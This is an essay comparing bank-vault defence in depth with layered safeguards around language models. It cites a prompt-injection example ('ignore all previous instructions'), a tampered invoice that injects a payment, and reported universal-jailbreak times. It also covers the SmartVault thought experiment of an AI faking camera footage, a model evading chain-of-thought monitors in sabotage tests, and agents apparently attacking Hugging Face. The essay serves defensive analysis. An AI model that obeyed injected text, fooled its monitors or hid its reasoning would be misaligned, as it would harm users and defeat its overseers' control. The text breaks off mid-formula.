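# Defense in depth around an unreliable barrier: what a bank vault shows about layered controls

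## The vault, its layers and the weak door

A bank vault is a room of reinforced concrete and steel in which a bank keeps cash, documents and its customers' valuables. To back up the door, the bank adds locks that open only at certain hours, alarms, cameras, guards and an insurance policy. Engineers call this defense in depth, which means placing several protective measures, or layers, so that the failure of one does not by itself cause harm.

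Layered controls matter most when one part sometimes fails and nobody can currently fix it. A language model, an AI system that has learned from large amounts of text to produce text or propose actions, is such a part. Developers train these models to refuse harmful requests, but people keep finding wordings that get past the training. Other layers can sometimes make up for this weakness, but one has to know what each layer contributes to tell whether they do or only appear to.

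### What each part of a vault is for

The gold vault of the Federal Reserve Bank of New York is a convenient example because the bank has published a description of it, reprinted in the Minneapolis Fed's *The World's Goldkeeper* (1991). The vault lies 80 feet below street level, on Manhattan's bedrock, and early in 1991 it held about 315 million troy ounces of gold, worth about $126 billion at $400 an ounce. A steel cylinder takes the place of a door. It is nine feet tall, weighs 90 tons and turns inside a 140-ton frame, and a narrow passage through it is the only way in. When staff rotate the cylinder by 90 degrees, solid steel blocks the opening. They then lower the cylinder three-eighths of an inch into the frame, like a cork into a bottle, and two levers push eight large bolts into it.

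The steel is a barrier, meaning a layer that stands directly in the attacker's way. No barrier resists forever, and the industry rates vault doors in minutes, so the steel is most useful when cameras and alarms reveal an attack in time. In New York, an electronic system alerts a central guardroom whenever the vault opens or closes, and guards watch closed-circuit television. Untapped Cities' *A 90-Ton Cylinder Protects the Gold Vault* (2018) also mentions motion sensors. These devices only detect an attack, so guards must respond to it. When the alarm system alerts them, they seal every security area and every exit from the bank.

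A time lock is a clock that holds the door shut until a set hour, even against the bank's own staff. The textbook chapter *Locks and Alarms* gives the case of a manager whose family criminals have taken hostage. Cameras do little to help him, and a combination lock does nothing, since he knows the combination. A time lock helps, at least overnight, because nobody can open the door before the set hour, whatever their reason. It is the vault's example of a fixed limit, a control that follows a simple rule and leaves no room for judgement.

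The New York Fed also guards against its own employees. No individual has all the combinations, and one member each from the auditing, vault services and protection divisions must be present whenever anyone, even the bank's president, enters the vault.

Insurance is the last layer. It transfers losses to an insurer, usually up to a limit, but does not prevent or detect them.

### What regulators ask for

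American bank regulators have long asked for a set of security measures. The current rule for many banks is section 326.3 of title 12 of the Code of Federal Regulations, in *Minimum Security Procedures* (2018) from the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which supervises them. Each bank must have a vault, safe or other secure space, an alarm that promptly notifies the police, tamper-resistant locks on outside doors and windows, and lighting around any vault visible from outside. The bank's security officer decides what else is appropriate, and must consider the distance to the nearest police, the amount of money exposed and the "other security measures in effect". That last item shows that the measures are to be judged together, so a weakness in one place is a reason to add protection in another.

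The rule sets a fairly thin minimum. It includes a camera only as an example of a procedure that might help identify criminals, and it doesn't mention time locks, guards or insurance. An older standard, the Federal Reserve's *Minimum Security Devices and Procedures* (1969), went further. It called for vault walls of reinforced concrete at least 18 inches thick and a door with a combination lock, a time lock and a lockable day-gate. It also called for a burglar alarm that could detect an attack on the vault's door, walls, floor or ceiling, with 80 hours of reserve power, enough to last through a normal weekend. The law behind the standard, the Bank Protection Act of 1968, directed regulators to ask insurers whether banks with better devices could pay lower premiums.

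### Defense in depth, and two things it is not

"Defense in depth" began as a military phrase. According to *Defense in Depth*, a history page for students from the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the French and German armies devised the strategy in the First World War to keep an enemy from breaking through the front. They built a deep system of connected trenches and strong points behind the front line, so that an army could lose the line without losing everything behind it. Nuclear engineers adopted the phrase for reactors, and it became the NRC's official metaphor for protecting the public from radiation. The US National Security Agency later promoted the same idea for computer systems.

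Wide use has blurred the meaning of "defense in depth". Drouin, Wagner and colleagues (2016), in *Historical Review and Observations of Defense-in-Depth*, concede that even within nuclear safety, people have not always used or defined the term consistently. The NRC's *Defense in depth* gives a workable definition: multiple independent and redundant layers that compensate for human and mechanical failures, so that a plant never relies on one layer alone, "no matter how robust".

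"Redundant" and "independent" are separate requirements in that definition. A blog post by the NRC (2016) explains redundancy as having several components that perform the same function, such as several pumps instead of one. Independence means that the failure of one layer does not make the failure of another more likely. Two identical locks on a door are redundant but may be hardly independent. *Locks and Alarms* describes a technique called bumping, in which an intruder inserts a specially cut key and taps it with a mallet, making the pins inside the lock jump far enough for it to turn. Bumping takes little skill and works on the type of lock that holds 70% of the American domestic market. A second lock of this type would delay a burglar who can bump the first by only a few more taps.

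A single very strong barrier also fails the definition. Its owner has to be right about both how strong it is and where the attack will come. An NRC review of defense in depth describes its ultimate purpose as compensating for uncertainty, including a lack of operating experience with new technologies and gaps in what engineers know about component reliability. On this view, owners add layers because they don't know how good the first one is. An owner who knew the first layer was good enough would have much less reason to add others.

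Over the weekend after Christmas 2025, thieves entered a branch of the Sparkasse, a savings bank, in the German city of Gelsenkirchen. Hallam (2026), in *Germany*, reported for the broadcaster DW that they came in from the car park through an emergency exit that nobody should have been able to open from outside. They then drilled a hole 40 centimetres wide through the vault wall, so the strength of the vault door made no difference, and broke into almost all of the 3,256 safe deposit boxes. The bank's computers logged the first forced box at 10:45 on 27 December, but nobody discovered the burglary until 29 December, when a fire alarm went off for the second time.

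The head of the bank answered his critics that the thieves had evaded "multiple independent security mechanisms". Because several mechanisms failed over the same weekend, they may have been less independent than the bank believed, even if he described the equipment accurately. In January the police could not yet say whether someone had switched off the alarms, whether they were faulty or whether the thieves had found a way round them. n-tv's *Prozesse um Sparkassen-Einbruch mit Millionenbeute vorerst ausgesetzt* (2026) reports that a court has suspended the first customers' lawsuits while it seeks an expert opinion on how the bank protected the boxes. Some customers are claiming up to €390,000, but the bank's insurance covers each box only up to €10,300.

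When a layer works, there is less to tell. Hilpert's *Schließfacheinbrüche*, a report on similar burglaries across Germany, mentions a 2013 attempt on a Deutsche Bank branch in Berlin. A sensor in the wall set off an alarm, and the thieves left their drill stuck in the concrete.

### Three ways of being unreliable

"Unreliable" covers at least three conditions, and they call for different remedies.

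A part can break down by chance. *Locks and Alarms* describes an expensive high-security lock on a family's front door that began to stick open after a few years because some of its ball bearings had fallen out. Nobody chose when it failed, so a second lock of the same make would probably still have been working that day. Adding a second identical part therefore helps a good deal against random breakdown, and so do inspection and regular replacement.

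A part can also have a built-in flaw that makes it fail every time on the same inputs. The same chapter describes a popular high-security deadbolt that anyone could open by sliding a narrow screwdriver down the keyway and turning the end of the bolt. The design had been on sale for more than twenty years without the manufacturer knowing about the flaw. If a machine had turned the correct key in this lock ten thousand times, the lock would have passed every trial, because none of them involved a screwdriver. Adding a second lock of the same design would not help, since the same screwdriver opens both.

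An opponent can also cause a failure deliberately. In one of the chapter's scenarios, a thief waits for a stormy night, sets off a gallery's alarm and hides in the bushes. The guards come out and find nothing. Half an hour later he sets it off again, the guards stay indoors, and he goes in. The sensor worked both times, but the guards had stopped trusting it, as the thief intended. The gallery could not have estimated the likelihood of this from years without an incident, because it depends on whether a competent thief wants the paintings.

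Real components can suffer from all three at once. The built-in flaw and the provoked failure are harder to plan layers around, because a component's past performance reveals little about either.

### Why a language model is a weak door

A language model has a bad combination of these faults. Its answers usually vary by chance, so it may refuse a request once and grant it on another try. Every copy of a model has the same learned behaviour, so a wording that defeats one copy is likely to defeat the others. Some people spend their time searching for such wordings.

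Attackers have two main routes, jailbreaks and prompt injections. A jailbreak is an input that makes the model do what its developers trained it to refuse. The attacker types it directly, and it may be as simple as a request for a fictional story that contains the forbidden instructions. In a prompt injection, the attacker hides text in something the model will read, such as an email or a web page, and the text makes the model follow the attacker instead of its user. The user may be innocent and never see the text.

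*Why AI Keeps Falling for Prompt Injection Attacks*, an essay on Bruce Schneier's blog Schneier on Security, uses "prompt injection" for both. It gives the example of a drive-through customer who orders a cheeseburger, then tells the worker to ignore all previous instructions and hand over the contents of the cash drawer. The worker will refuse, because they know who the customer is, who the manager is, and which of them may give orders about the till. A language model receives the restaurant's instructions and the customer's words as one run of text, and has no reliable way to distinguish the restaurant's authority from the customer's. Developers can block a particular trick once they know about it, but according to the essay they cannot block the whole class, because there is no end to the tricks that haven't been tried.

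The essay is an argument and gives no measured failure rates. Some of its claims are also stronger than its argument needs. It calls the problem "unsolvable" in one place but says in another that nobody knows whether an immune model is possible. It also says that current models fall for tricks that would not fool a third-grader, but the technology changes from month to month, and a newer model may well be much harder to fool. These weaknesses don't affect the more modest claim that no known training method guarantees that a model will resist every jailbreak or injection. Anyone who builds on a model therefore has to assume that some message will eventually get through. The essay's advice for the restaurant, to train the system narrowly on food orders and have it pass everything else to a manager, follows from that assumption.

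### A bank's payment assistant

Suppose a bank offers its customers an assistant built on a language model. It reads their messages and attachments and proposes payments for the bank's ordinary software to carry out. A customer forwards a plumber's invoice and asks the assistant to pay it. Somebody has tampered with the invoice, adding an instruction in tiny, pale type to send €9,000 to an account the customer has never heard of.

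The attack resembles one that worried people long before language models existed. *Locks and Alarms* points out that spending $10 million to protect a vault holding $100 million of diamonds makes little sense if a criminal can slip a false delivery order into the company's system and send a courier to collect the diamonds from reception. The payment assistant resembles that reception desk, and its layers correspond roughly to those of the vault.

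| Part of the vault | What it does | Counterpart in the payment assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Door | Resists | The model's trained refusal of illegitimate instructions |
| Cameras and alarms | Detect | Monitoring of messages and proposed payments |
| Time lock | Stays shut until a set hour, whoever asks | A delay before money leaves, with fixed caps on amounts |
| Guards | Respond | Staff who can halt a payment or the assistant itself |
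| Insurance | Pays | Cover for the losses that remain |

If the door holds, the model ignores the pale type and pays the plumber. If it fails, the model proposes the €9,000 payment, and the outcome depends on the other layers. Suppose the bank's software rejects any payment above €2,000 to a new recipient and holds smaller ones for a day. It will then block the €9,000 payment even if the model classifies the invoice as genuine. An attacker who knows the cap will ask for €1,900 instead. The monitoring must then flag the unusual recipient within the day, and a member of staff must stop the transfer. If either step fails, the money is gone and the insurer may owe the customer €1,900.

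The analogy needs testing layer by layer. The Gelsenkirchen thieves had to bring a heavy drill to one building and spend hours there, whereas anyone can send a bank a thousand messages for almost no money and keep the one that works. A vault can stay shut all night without inconveniencing honest customers, but the assistant serves them at every hour, so any layer strict enough to stop thieves will obstruct some honest customers too. Monitoring may be the layer that least resembles its counterpart in the vault. If the bank uses a second language model to watch the first, that model has to read the same invoice, including the pale type, which could mislead it too.

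## Doors, cameras and guards: delay, detection and response

### What a door's rating promises

Manufacturers sell a vault door as a delay, and the buyer chooses how long a delay to buy. The American standard for bank and shop vaults, UL 608, is ULSE's *Burglary Resistant Vault Doors and Modular Panels* (2004). Under it, a Class M door holds for 15 minutes of net working time, Class 1 for 30, Class 2 for 60 and Class 3 for 120. The attack may combine common mechanical tools, electric tools and cutting torches, but the standard excludes explosives and the burning bar, a lance that cuts through most barrier materials quickly. Safe engineers use burning bars to open vaults when the combination has been lost, and *Locks and Alarms* points out that robbers can get them too.

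The General Services Administration's *Door, Vault, Security* (2000) is the US government's specification for the doors of rooms that hold classified documents. It rates a Class 5-V door against three kinds of entry, which differ in the traces they leave.

| Kind of entry | What the intruder leaves behind | Tools in the test | Required resistance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forced | Damage that any user of the door would notice | Hand tools without power | 10 man-minutes |
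| Covert | Damage repaired well enough to fool a user, but not an inspector | Up to 70 kg in two bags, including ordinary drills and small gas torches, but no burning bars or explosives | 30 man-minutes |
| Surreptitious | Nothing that even a qualified inspector would find | Any tools up to 70 kg | 20 man-hours |

A man-minute is one person's work for one minute. Two testers may work at once, so they could use ten man-minutes in five clock minutes. The DoD Lock Program's *Introduction to Vault Doors*, a guide for the US armed forces, lists these figures in ordinary minutes and hours, so a buyer who reads only the guide may expect more time than the test guarantees.

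The door has to hold longest against the attack that is hardest to detect. Forced entry leaves damage that somebody will find, so the agency at least knows that its secrets are out. If a spy opens the lock without a trace and photographs the papers, nobody knows to respond.

All these figures depend on the tools used in the test. In *Locks and Alarms*, the Cambridge security engineer Ross Anderson observes that the typical bank vault is certified to resist attack for ten minutes, yet a fire crew with a modern angle grinder can get through in two. Under the government's specification, a door comes off the approved list if testers find a new technique that defeats it within the rules. Each door also carries a label limiting the certified protection to the door itself, "and not to the vault proper". The burglars in Gelsenkirchen got in through a hole in the wall, which a door's certification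 does not cover.

### Deter, detect, alarm, delay, respond

Delaying an intruder is useful only if someone responds. Anderson describes physical protection as a sequence of five steps: deter, detect, alarm, delay and respond. Concrete walls or an inconspicuous building may deter a burglar. Sensors then detect those who try anyway, the alarm alerts people who can act, barriers slow the intruder down, and guards or police arrive.

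How much each step helps depends on the place. Anderson cites a survey of householders in Greenwich, Connecticut, in which locks and deadbolts had essentially no effect on burglary, because burglars could always get in through a window. Alarms and visible signs of occupancy, such as cars in the drive, deterred burglars best. He also cites research that found cameras deter crime only in places such as car parks with a single exit, where an offender might fear getting trapped.

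Owners often spend their money on one step and neglect the next. In one of Anderson's scenarios, a gallery glues a sensitive optical fibre to the back of its Picasso. A thief comes in as a tourist, hides in a broom cupboard until one in the morning, takes the painting and runs for the fire exit. The alarm goes off at once, but he is on his motorbike within a minute, and the police arrive eleven minutes later. A more sensitive fibre would not have helped, because the gallery detected the theft immediately. It needed something to delay the thief for another eleven minutes, guards much closer by, or a search of the cupboards at closing time.

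### Only the delay after detection counts

The same reasoning applies to a vault, where each step is easier to quantify. Suppose the door holds for 30 minutes and the thieves need another 10 inside to collect what they came for. A vibration sensor on the outside of the wall triggers an alarm two minutes into the attack. Staff take three minutes to confirm that the alarm is real, and guards take another 15 to travel to the vault. The guards arrive at minute 20, while the thieves are still outside the door.

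Suppose the sensor is inside the vault instead, and is just as reliable, with the same door, staff and guards. It has nothing to detect until the door gives way, so it fires at minute 30. The guards arrive at minute 48, eight minutes after the thieves left at minute 40.

If the owner bought a 60-minute door but left the sensor inside, the theft, the alarm and the guards' arrival would all come half an hour later, and the thieves would still leave eight minutes before the guards got there.

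| Minutes from the start of the attack | Wall sensor, 30-minute door | Inside sensor, 30-minute door | Inside sensor, 60-minute door |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensor fires | 2 | 30 | 60 |
| Thieves get through the door | 30 | 30 | 60 |
| Thieves leave | 40 | 40 | 70 |
| Guards arrive | 20 | 48 | 78 |

A US military design handbook, *MIL-HDBK-1013/1A*, states the rule behind these figures. Designers may count the time it takes to break through a barrier only if the sensors detect the intruder before, at or near the outside of that barrier, because guards can't begin to respond until the attack is detected and assessed. With the inside sensor, the 30 minutes it takes to get through the steel therefore don't count, which leaves only the 10 minutes of looting. Stronger deposit boxes would help more than a stronger door. If the boxes took 20 minutes to loot instead of 10, the guards would arrive two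 minutes before the thieves finished.

The handbook also distinguishes between keeping intruders out and catching them before they get away. For weapons it favours keeping intruders out, since a thief who reaches the weapons can use them against the guards. For ordinary property, catching the thief on the way out is enough, so the designer may also count the time the thief needs to leave. In the example with the wall sensor, guards who took up to 25 minutes to travel would reach the vault by the time the door gave way, and guards who took up to 35 minutes could still catch the thieves before they left.

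### EASI, a model of the race

Real times vary. A thief may drill badly, or the guards may meet traffic. Sandia National Laboratories, an American nuclear weapons laboratory, devised a simple model in the 1970s that treats the race as a matter of probability. It goes by the name of EASI, for Estimate of Adversary Sequence Interruption. For a path with one sensor, the formula is

P(I) = P(D) × P(C) × P(R).

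P(I) is the probability that guards interrupt the intruder. P(D) is the probability that the sensor detects the attack, P(C) the probability that the alarm reaches the guards, and P(R) the probability that they arrive before the intruder has finished. The model calculates P(R) by comparing the time the intruder still needs after detection with the time the guards need to respond. Both times are uncertain, and the model usually treats them as normally distributed, with a bell curve around an average.

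In the earlier example of the 30-minute door, suppose that the sensor detects an attack 90% of the time and the alarm gets through 95% of the time. Suppose also that the remaining drilling time, the looting time and the guards' 18-minute response time each have a standard deviation of 30% of their average. With the wall sensor, the thieves still need 38 minutes on average when the alarm sounds, and the guards arrive before they finish about 97% of the time. Multiplying the three probabilities gives an 83% chance of interruption. With the inside sensor, the thieves need only 10 more minutes on average, so the guards arrive in time about 10% of the time and the chance of interruption is 8%.

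An owner who believed in adding layers might install both. The inside sensor then matters only when the wall sensor has missed the attack:

P(I) = P(C) × [P(D₁) × P(R₁) + (1 − P(D₁)) × P(D₂) × P(R₂)].

Subscript 1 refers to the wall sensor and 2 to the inside sensor. The result is 84%, less than one percentage point above the wall sensor alone. The inside sensor adds so little because its warning comes too late for anyone to act on. The formula also assumes that the two sensors miss attacks independently, so 84% is too high if one fault can disable both.

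EASI follows one path at a time, so the analyst has to guess which way the intruder will come. It estimates only whether the guards will arrive in time, and a single unarmed guard might interrupt a gang without stopping it. Some of its inputs are also guesses, especially the chance of detecting someone who has studied the sensors. Motion detectors can miss a person who moves very slowly, and a door switch won't detect a thief who comes through the wall. The 83% is therefore best used to compare layouts, since it would be a poor estimate of what a skilled gang could do.

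### Most alarms are false

Sensors far from the valuables detect an intruder earlier, which leaves more time to respond, but they also give the most false alarms. Anderson calls this the principal dilemma of alarm design. Close to the protected object, the owner can control the environment tightly and keep false alarms rare. At the perimeter, passing lorries can make vibration detectors useless, and a hurricane can swamp a town's police with thousands of false alarms.

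Even a good detector produces mostly false alarms when attacks are rare. Suppose a company monitors a million sessions with its language model, and ten of them are hostile. The monitor detects 95% of hostile sessions and wrongly flags 0.1% of harmless ones. On average, it catches 9.5 of the ten hostile sessions and raises about 1,000 false alarms on the other 999,990. About 1% of its roughly 1,010 alarms are therefore real.

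Raising detection from 95% to 100% would leave the share of alarms that are real attacks at about 1%. Cutting the false-alarm rate from 0.1% to 0.01% would raise it to about 9%. So once a monitor catches most attacks, reducing false alarms usually helps the people who answer its alarms more than improving detection further.

At three minutes each, checking the 1,010 alarms would take about 50 hours, and only nine or ten of them are real. A reviewer who dismissed every alarm unread would be right 99% of the time. Few reviewers would do this deliberately, but their attention could easily fade after several hundred alarms. Anderson reports that a false-alarm rate above about 15% degrades the performance of radar operators in electronic warfare, and that most people who respond to intruder alarms face a rate well above that.

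Many police forces also adapt to false alarms. They tolerate three to five a year from one address, then refuse to send a car until the alarm company or a keyholder has gone to look. In the vault example, suppose this adds 30 minutes to the three minutes staff already spend checking. The wall sensor still fires at minute 2, but the guards now arrive at minute 50, ten minutes after the thieves have gone. The sensor has lost nearly all its value, even though it hasn't missed an attack. A thief can also cause this deliberately, as the one outside the gallery did on a stormy night.

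### Three break-ins

Thieves entered the Louvre in Paris on 19 October 2025 and left with crown jewels worth $102 million. ASIS International's *Museum Security Louvre Heist* describes how they parked a small lift truck against the museum, rode it up to a balcony and cut through the window of the Apollo Gallery. That set off one alarm, and they set off another within minutes by cutting into the display cases. An inquiry for France's culture ministry later concluded that they escaped with about 30 seconds to spare. Reuters' *Lapses gave Louvre thieves crucial 30-second advantage against police, inquiry finds* (2025) lists an easily breakable window and delayed camera footage among the causes.

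A working camera inside the gallery filmed the break-in, but *Louvre robbery would have been foiled if police alerted 30 seconds earlier* (Soufi Burridge and Shalvey, 2025) reports that nobody was watching its feed. The control room had too few screens to show every camera at once, and Smithsonian Magazine's *Louvre robbers escaped with less than a minute to spare* reports that staff took up to eight minutes to switch to the right feed. They then told the police which gallery to go to but not which end, and the police went to the wrong end.

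The glass and the cases did not delay the thieves long enough for the response the museum had. Thicker glass, another screen, or a fuller message to the police could have made up the 30 seconds. Even then, the officers might not have stopped four thieves, a possibility EASI also leaves out.

In the 2015 burglary in Hatton Garden, London's jewellery district, a concrete wall gave the police many hours to respond to an alarm call, but they did not. *Locks and Alarms* recounts that over the Easter weekend a gang of mostly elderly burglars drilled through the 20-inch wall of a safe deposit company and stole £14 million in diamonds. One of them had posed as a telephone engineer to tamper with the security system, and he used a jammer to block the alarm signal. The Metropolitan Police later acknowledged that the alarm company had still rung them shortly after midnight on Good Friday, and that they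 had graded the call as needing no response. A guard checked the building from outside, noticed nothing wrong and left. When a piece of their equipment failed, the burglars had time to leave on Friday morning, buy a replacement and return late on Saturday.

The third case involves AI agents, which are language models that use software to carry out tasks. Between 11 and 13 July 2026, someone attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July. According to OpenAI's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026), the company found on 20 July that its own agents had probably carried out the attack, and moved to contain them.

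Hugging Face may have noticed the intrusion well before it went public, so we can't tell from these dates how quickly it detected the attack. The dates are more informative about OpenAI, which was in the best position to stop the agents. It identified them nine days after the attack began and a week after it ended, so its response could limit only what they might do next. OpenAI's later changes address this delay. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes monitoring of every internal use of OpenAI's next flagship model in which the model can operate tools, with an alert that pages people who can stop the work. This should shorten the response considerably, provided the alerts come early and the people on call still trust them.

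### Hours to a jailbreak

For a language model's refusals, the rough equivalent of a door rating is the number of hours experts need to find a universal jailbreak, one that works across many kinds of harmful request. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI systems, has a red team that records this figure. Red teams are specialists who attack a system with its owner's permission to find its weaknesses. In the talk *State of Jailbreaks*, the team's leader, Davies (2025), stresses that this is a demanding test. A universal jailbreak is a "recipe" for repeatedly getting harmful and accurate information out of a chatbot, whereas anyone may get one to make a single toxic remark.

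The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* compares how long it took to jailbreak two leading systems, released six months apart, on requests about biological misuse. The earlier one took 10 minutes because the team could use a jailbreak that was already public. The later one took more than seven hours, about forty times as long, and required a new technique. Despite this improvement, the institute had found a universal jailbreak for every system it had tested, and the answers it extracted were nearly as accurate as those of a similar model with no safeguards.

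More recent results are similar. In spring 2026 the team found a universal jailbreak for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in six hours, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*. It worked on every malicious hacking request OpenAI supplied for the test, including multi-step tasks. OpenAI then updated its safeguards, but the institute could not verify the final version because of a configuration problem, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*. For the later GPT-5.6, *GPT-5.6 SOL Jailbreaks and Agentic Cyber Risk*, from the security vendor Penligent, reports, citing OpenAI's documentation, that the institute found universal jailbreaks for hacking in every round of testing before release, some within hours.

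The figures of seven hours in 2025 and six in 2026 concern different models and different kinds of misuse, so they don't show that safeguards have stopped improving. Davies gives about five hours for biological misuse and 10 minutes for other harmful content. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*, published by the research organisation FAR.AI in July 2026, estimates what an attacker would have to spend instead of counting hours, and reports a more than hundredfold difference among four leading models. Two of them, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, held against every attack FAR.AI ran, with no universal jailbreak below an estimated $14,000. That doesn't contradict the institute's findings, because a government team may bring skills and methods that FAR.AI did not try.

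Like a vault rating, expert hours measure work under stated conditions, and the result depends on the tools used. The New York Times' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) describes the team using a custom program to send thousands of automated questions and prompts to a resistant model until it complied. If software does more of the searching, a jailbreak could take fewer hours of human work even though the model is no weaker, just as a better grinder gets through the same vault door sooner.

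The larger difference is in repeat attacks. Burglars who take 30 minutes to open one door need about 30 minutes for the next one like it, but a jailbreak that takes seven hours to discover may take seconds to use, and whoever finds it can give it to other people. The seven hours measure how long the first success takes, much like the time it takes to cut a master key. Developers can sometimes block a jailbreak once they know of it, but not in open-weight models, which anyone may download and run. The UK AI Security Institute points out that users can also switch off any separate monitor, and that nobody can patch the copies they hold.

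Delay still counts only after detection. The seven hours an attacker must spend probing protect a model only if somebody notices the probing, recognises it as an attack and suspends the account before it succeeds. If nobody is monitoring, the delay protects the model no better than a vault door protects its contents over an unattended Easter weekend.

### When there is nothing left to interrupt

The vault timeline depends on harm taking time and on guards being able to undo some of it. Thieves must carry the jewels out, and police who catch them at the exit can return the jewels. Disclosed information can't be recovered this way. Once a model has shown a customer's account details to a stranger, an alarm even one second later can only start an investigation. In the handbook's terms, the owner has to prevent the loss altogether rather than catch the intruder on the way out.

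The same monitor on the bank's payment assistant can therefore be adequate for one harm and useless for another. If it flags a suspicious €1,900 transfer after an hour, staff still have 23 hours to cancel it because of the fixed delay on new recipients. If it flags a leaked account number after an hour, the customer saw the number almost an hour ago. To prevent leaks, the monitor has to check each answer before the customer sees it. It then works as a second door rather than a camera, so it makes every customer wait and sometimes blocks a legitimate request.

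Some leaks are more gradual than this. OpenAI argues in its system card that a single dangerous answer about biology is less worrying than it sounds, because someone trying to make a weapon would probably need repeated, tailored help over many steps. If so, there is again time between the first sign of trouble and the harm, when refusals, blocks and bans can still help. The argument is plausible for a long laboratory project, but OpenAI presents it as a hypothesis. It also depends on recognising the same person across many conversations, and that person may open several accounts or ask several models. The argument applies poorly to secrets that a single message can reveal in full, such as a password.

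### The tampered camera

Besides staying silent or going off so often that people ignore it, a detector can fail in a third way that is harder to notice. It can keep reporting that all is well when it isn't. The Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit that studies how to keep advanced AI systems honest and under control, published a thought experiment about this failure in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2021). Paul Christiano, Ajeya Cotra and Mark Xu imagine a SmartVault, a building that protects a diamond with a large array of locks, traps and other machinery. It is too complicated for people to operate, so an AI system runs it. The owners judge from camera footage whether the diamond is safe.

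The owners also train the system on those judgements, rewarding sequences of actions after which the footage shows the diamond in its place. The system can produce such footage by keeping the diamond there, or by letting it be stolen and putting a picture of it in front of the lens. The owners can't tell the two results apart, so they reward both equally. Training could therefore teach the system to fool the cameras, even though nobody intended it, if that ever proved easier than stopping thieves.

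Installing more cameras would make tampering harder, but it would not change what the owners are rewarding, and a sufficiently capable system might learn to fake the view from every camera. Christiano and his co-authors therefore look for another source of evidence. To plan its actions, the system must predict their consequences, and it may well predict that the diamond will be gone. This raises the question of whether the owners could train it simply to answer "Is the diamond still there?"

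Two different ways of answering would pass the training. The system might report what its own predictions imply, or it might work out what a person watching the footage would believe and report that. The two methods give different answers only when the tampering is good enough to fool the owners, and in those cases the owners have no correct answers to train with. "Eliciting Latent Knowledge" considers many training strategies and gives a counterexample to each, a possible way for the system to learn the wrong method, though it does not show that the problem has no solution.

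A thought experiment can't establish how often any of this would happen. It also assumes a system that understands the vault much better than its owners do, which may not be true of a present-day payment assistant. But some current monitors do depend on evidence that the monitored system produces. OpenAI's monitors read a model's chain of thought, the working it writes out before it answers. OpenAI found that GPT-6 Astra has more control over this text than its predecessor and is less likely to include incriminating information in it. When testers instructed the model to carry out certain acts of sabotage and avoid notice, it could sometimes evade the internal monitors. The model was following instructions in these tests, and OpenAI also found it less likely than its predecessor to break security rules overall. Still, the tests show that a model can influence the evidence people use to judge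 it, so a lack of alarms is less reassuring than it would be if the model couldn't affect that evidence.

A bank can keep some of its monitoring beyond the assistant's control. If the payment monitor reads only the assistant's summary of the plumber's invoice, a misled assistant will describe an ordinary bill and the monitor will find nothing wrong. If the monitor instead compares the account number on the transfer order with the customer's past payments, the assistant's description makes no difference. The bank's own software keeps those records, and the assistant cannot change them. The owners of the SmartVault have no such records, because all their evidence comes from inside a building that the AI system runs.

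## What independent layers would achieve

### Why miss rates multiply

A payment check that relies on the bank's own records is valuable because it can still work after the assistant has failed. The usual argument for adding layers like this has three premises:

1. Each layer stops some share of harmful attempts.
2. An attempt causes harm only if it gets past every layer.
3. The layers fail independently, so an attempt that has passed one layer is no more likely than any other to pass the next.

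If all three hold, the joint miss rate (the share of harmful attempts that every layer lets through) equals the product of the layers' separate miss rates.

Suppose a scanner for incoming documents misses 10% of tampered invoices, the bank's model follows 30% of the hidden instructions it reads, and a check on outgoing payments misses 10% of fraudulent ones. The joint miss rate is 0.1 × 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.003. Out of 1,000 tampered invoices, 100 get past the scanner, the model follows the instructions in 30 of those, and three payments leave the bank, compared with 300 if the model were the only barrier.

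Two fairly ordinary layers could, in theory, reduce the overall miss rate from 0.3 to 0.003. Achieving the same reduction by improving the model itself would mean removing 99% of its failures, which nobody knows how to do reliably.

Even when failures are related, the joint miss rate equals the first layer's miss rate times the second layer's miss rate on the attempts that got past the first, and so on for later layers. If the layers fail independently, the bank can replace those later figures with the miss rates it measured by testing each layer separately. If the same invoices tend to get past all three layers, the joint miss rate could be as high as 0.1, more than thirty times the product of the separate rates, with no change in the separate test results.

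### Same path or separate paths

Suppose a vault has two entrances, each with a lock that independently fails one time in ten, and thieves try both. They stay out only if both locks hold, which happens 0.9 × 0.9 = 81% of the time, so they get in 19% of the time. If the same two locks were on successive doors along one corridor, the thieves would have to defeat both, and they would get in only 0.1 × 0.1 = 1% of the time.

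The gap widens as the number of parts grows. Course notes from Auburn University give an example of four parts that each work 95% of the time. A system that needs only one of them to work fails about six times in a million, while a system that needs all four fails 18.5% of the time.

A vault with a strong door and a thin wall has no depth at the wall. Suppose layers at the door let through 0.3% of attacks, while thieves who attack the wall succeed 10% of the time. Thieves who try both get in 10.3% of the time. A perfect door would reduce this only to 10%, whereas a sensor and guards that stopped 90% of otherwise successful attacks on the wall would reduce it to 1.3%. The owner therefore has to know which paths each layer covers. A time lock covers only the door, but a motion sensor inside the vault can detect thieves however they got in, which helps if guards can still arrive in time.

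Paths are harder to see in software. Darapaneni, Padmaja K and Gnana Chaithra D (2026), in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, simulate a language model with several layers around it, using detection rates they chose for illustration. Against an injection that the user types directly, the model refuses 60% of the time, an input classifier catches 70% and an output filter catches 50%. Together they let 6% of these injections through.

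The same layers do much worse against injections hidden in documents. The model alone lets through 80% of them. Adding the input classifier reduces this only to 76%, because the classifier has no access to the documents that the system retrieves. Adding the output filter reduces it to 42%. The largest improvement, to 4.2%, comes from having a separate model without permissions read the untrusted documents, so that the model with permissions never reads them directly.

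In the simulation, requests for records the user has no right to see always pass the model and both classifiers. Only access control on the documents stops such requests, and it misses 2% of them. A bank that advertises four or five layers may therefore have only one against a particular attack.

### Reliable machines from unreliable parts

Mathematicians worked on a similar problem in the early days of computing, when machines had many parts that failed often. In *Probabilistic Logics and the Synthesis of Reliable Organisms from Unreliable Components*, lectures published in 1956, John von Neumann (1952) asked how to control errors in a long calculation. Each step can inherit errors from earlier steps and add its own, so a long enough calculation may end up worthless.

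His basic remedy was to run three copies of a machine and accept the answer that at least two of them give. If each copy errs with probability η, and the errors are independent, the majority errs with probability

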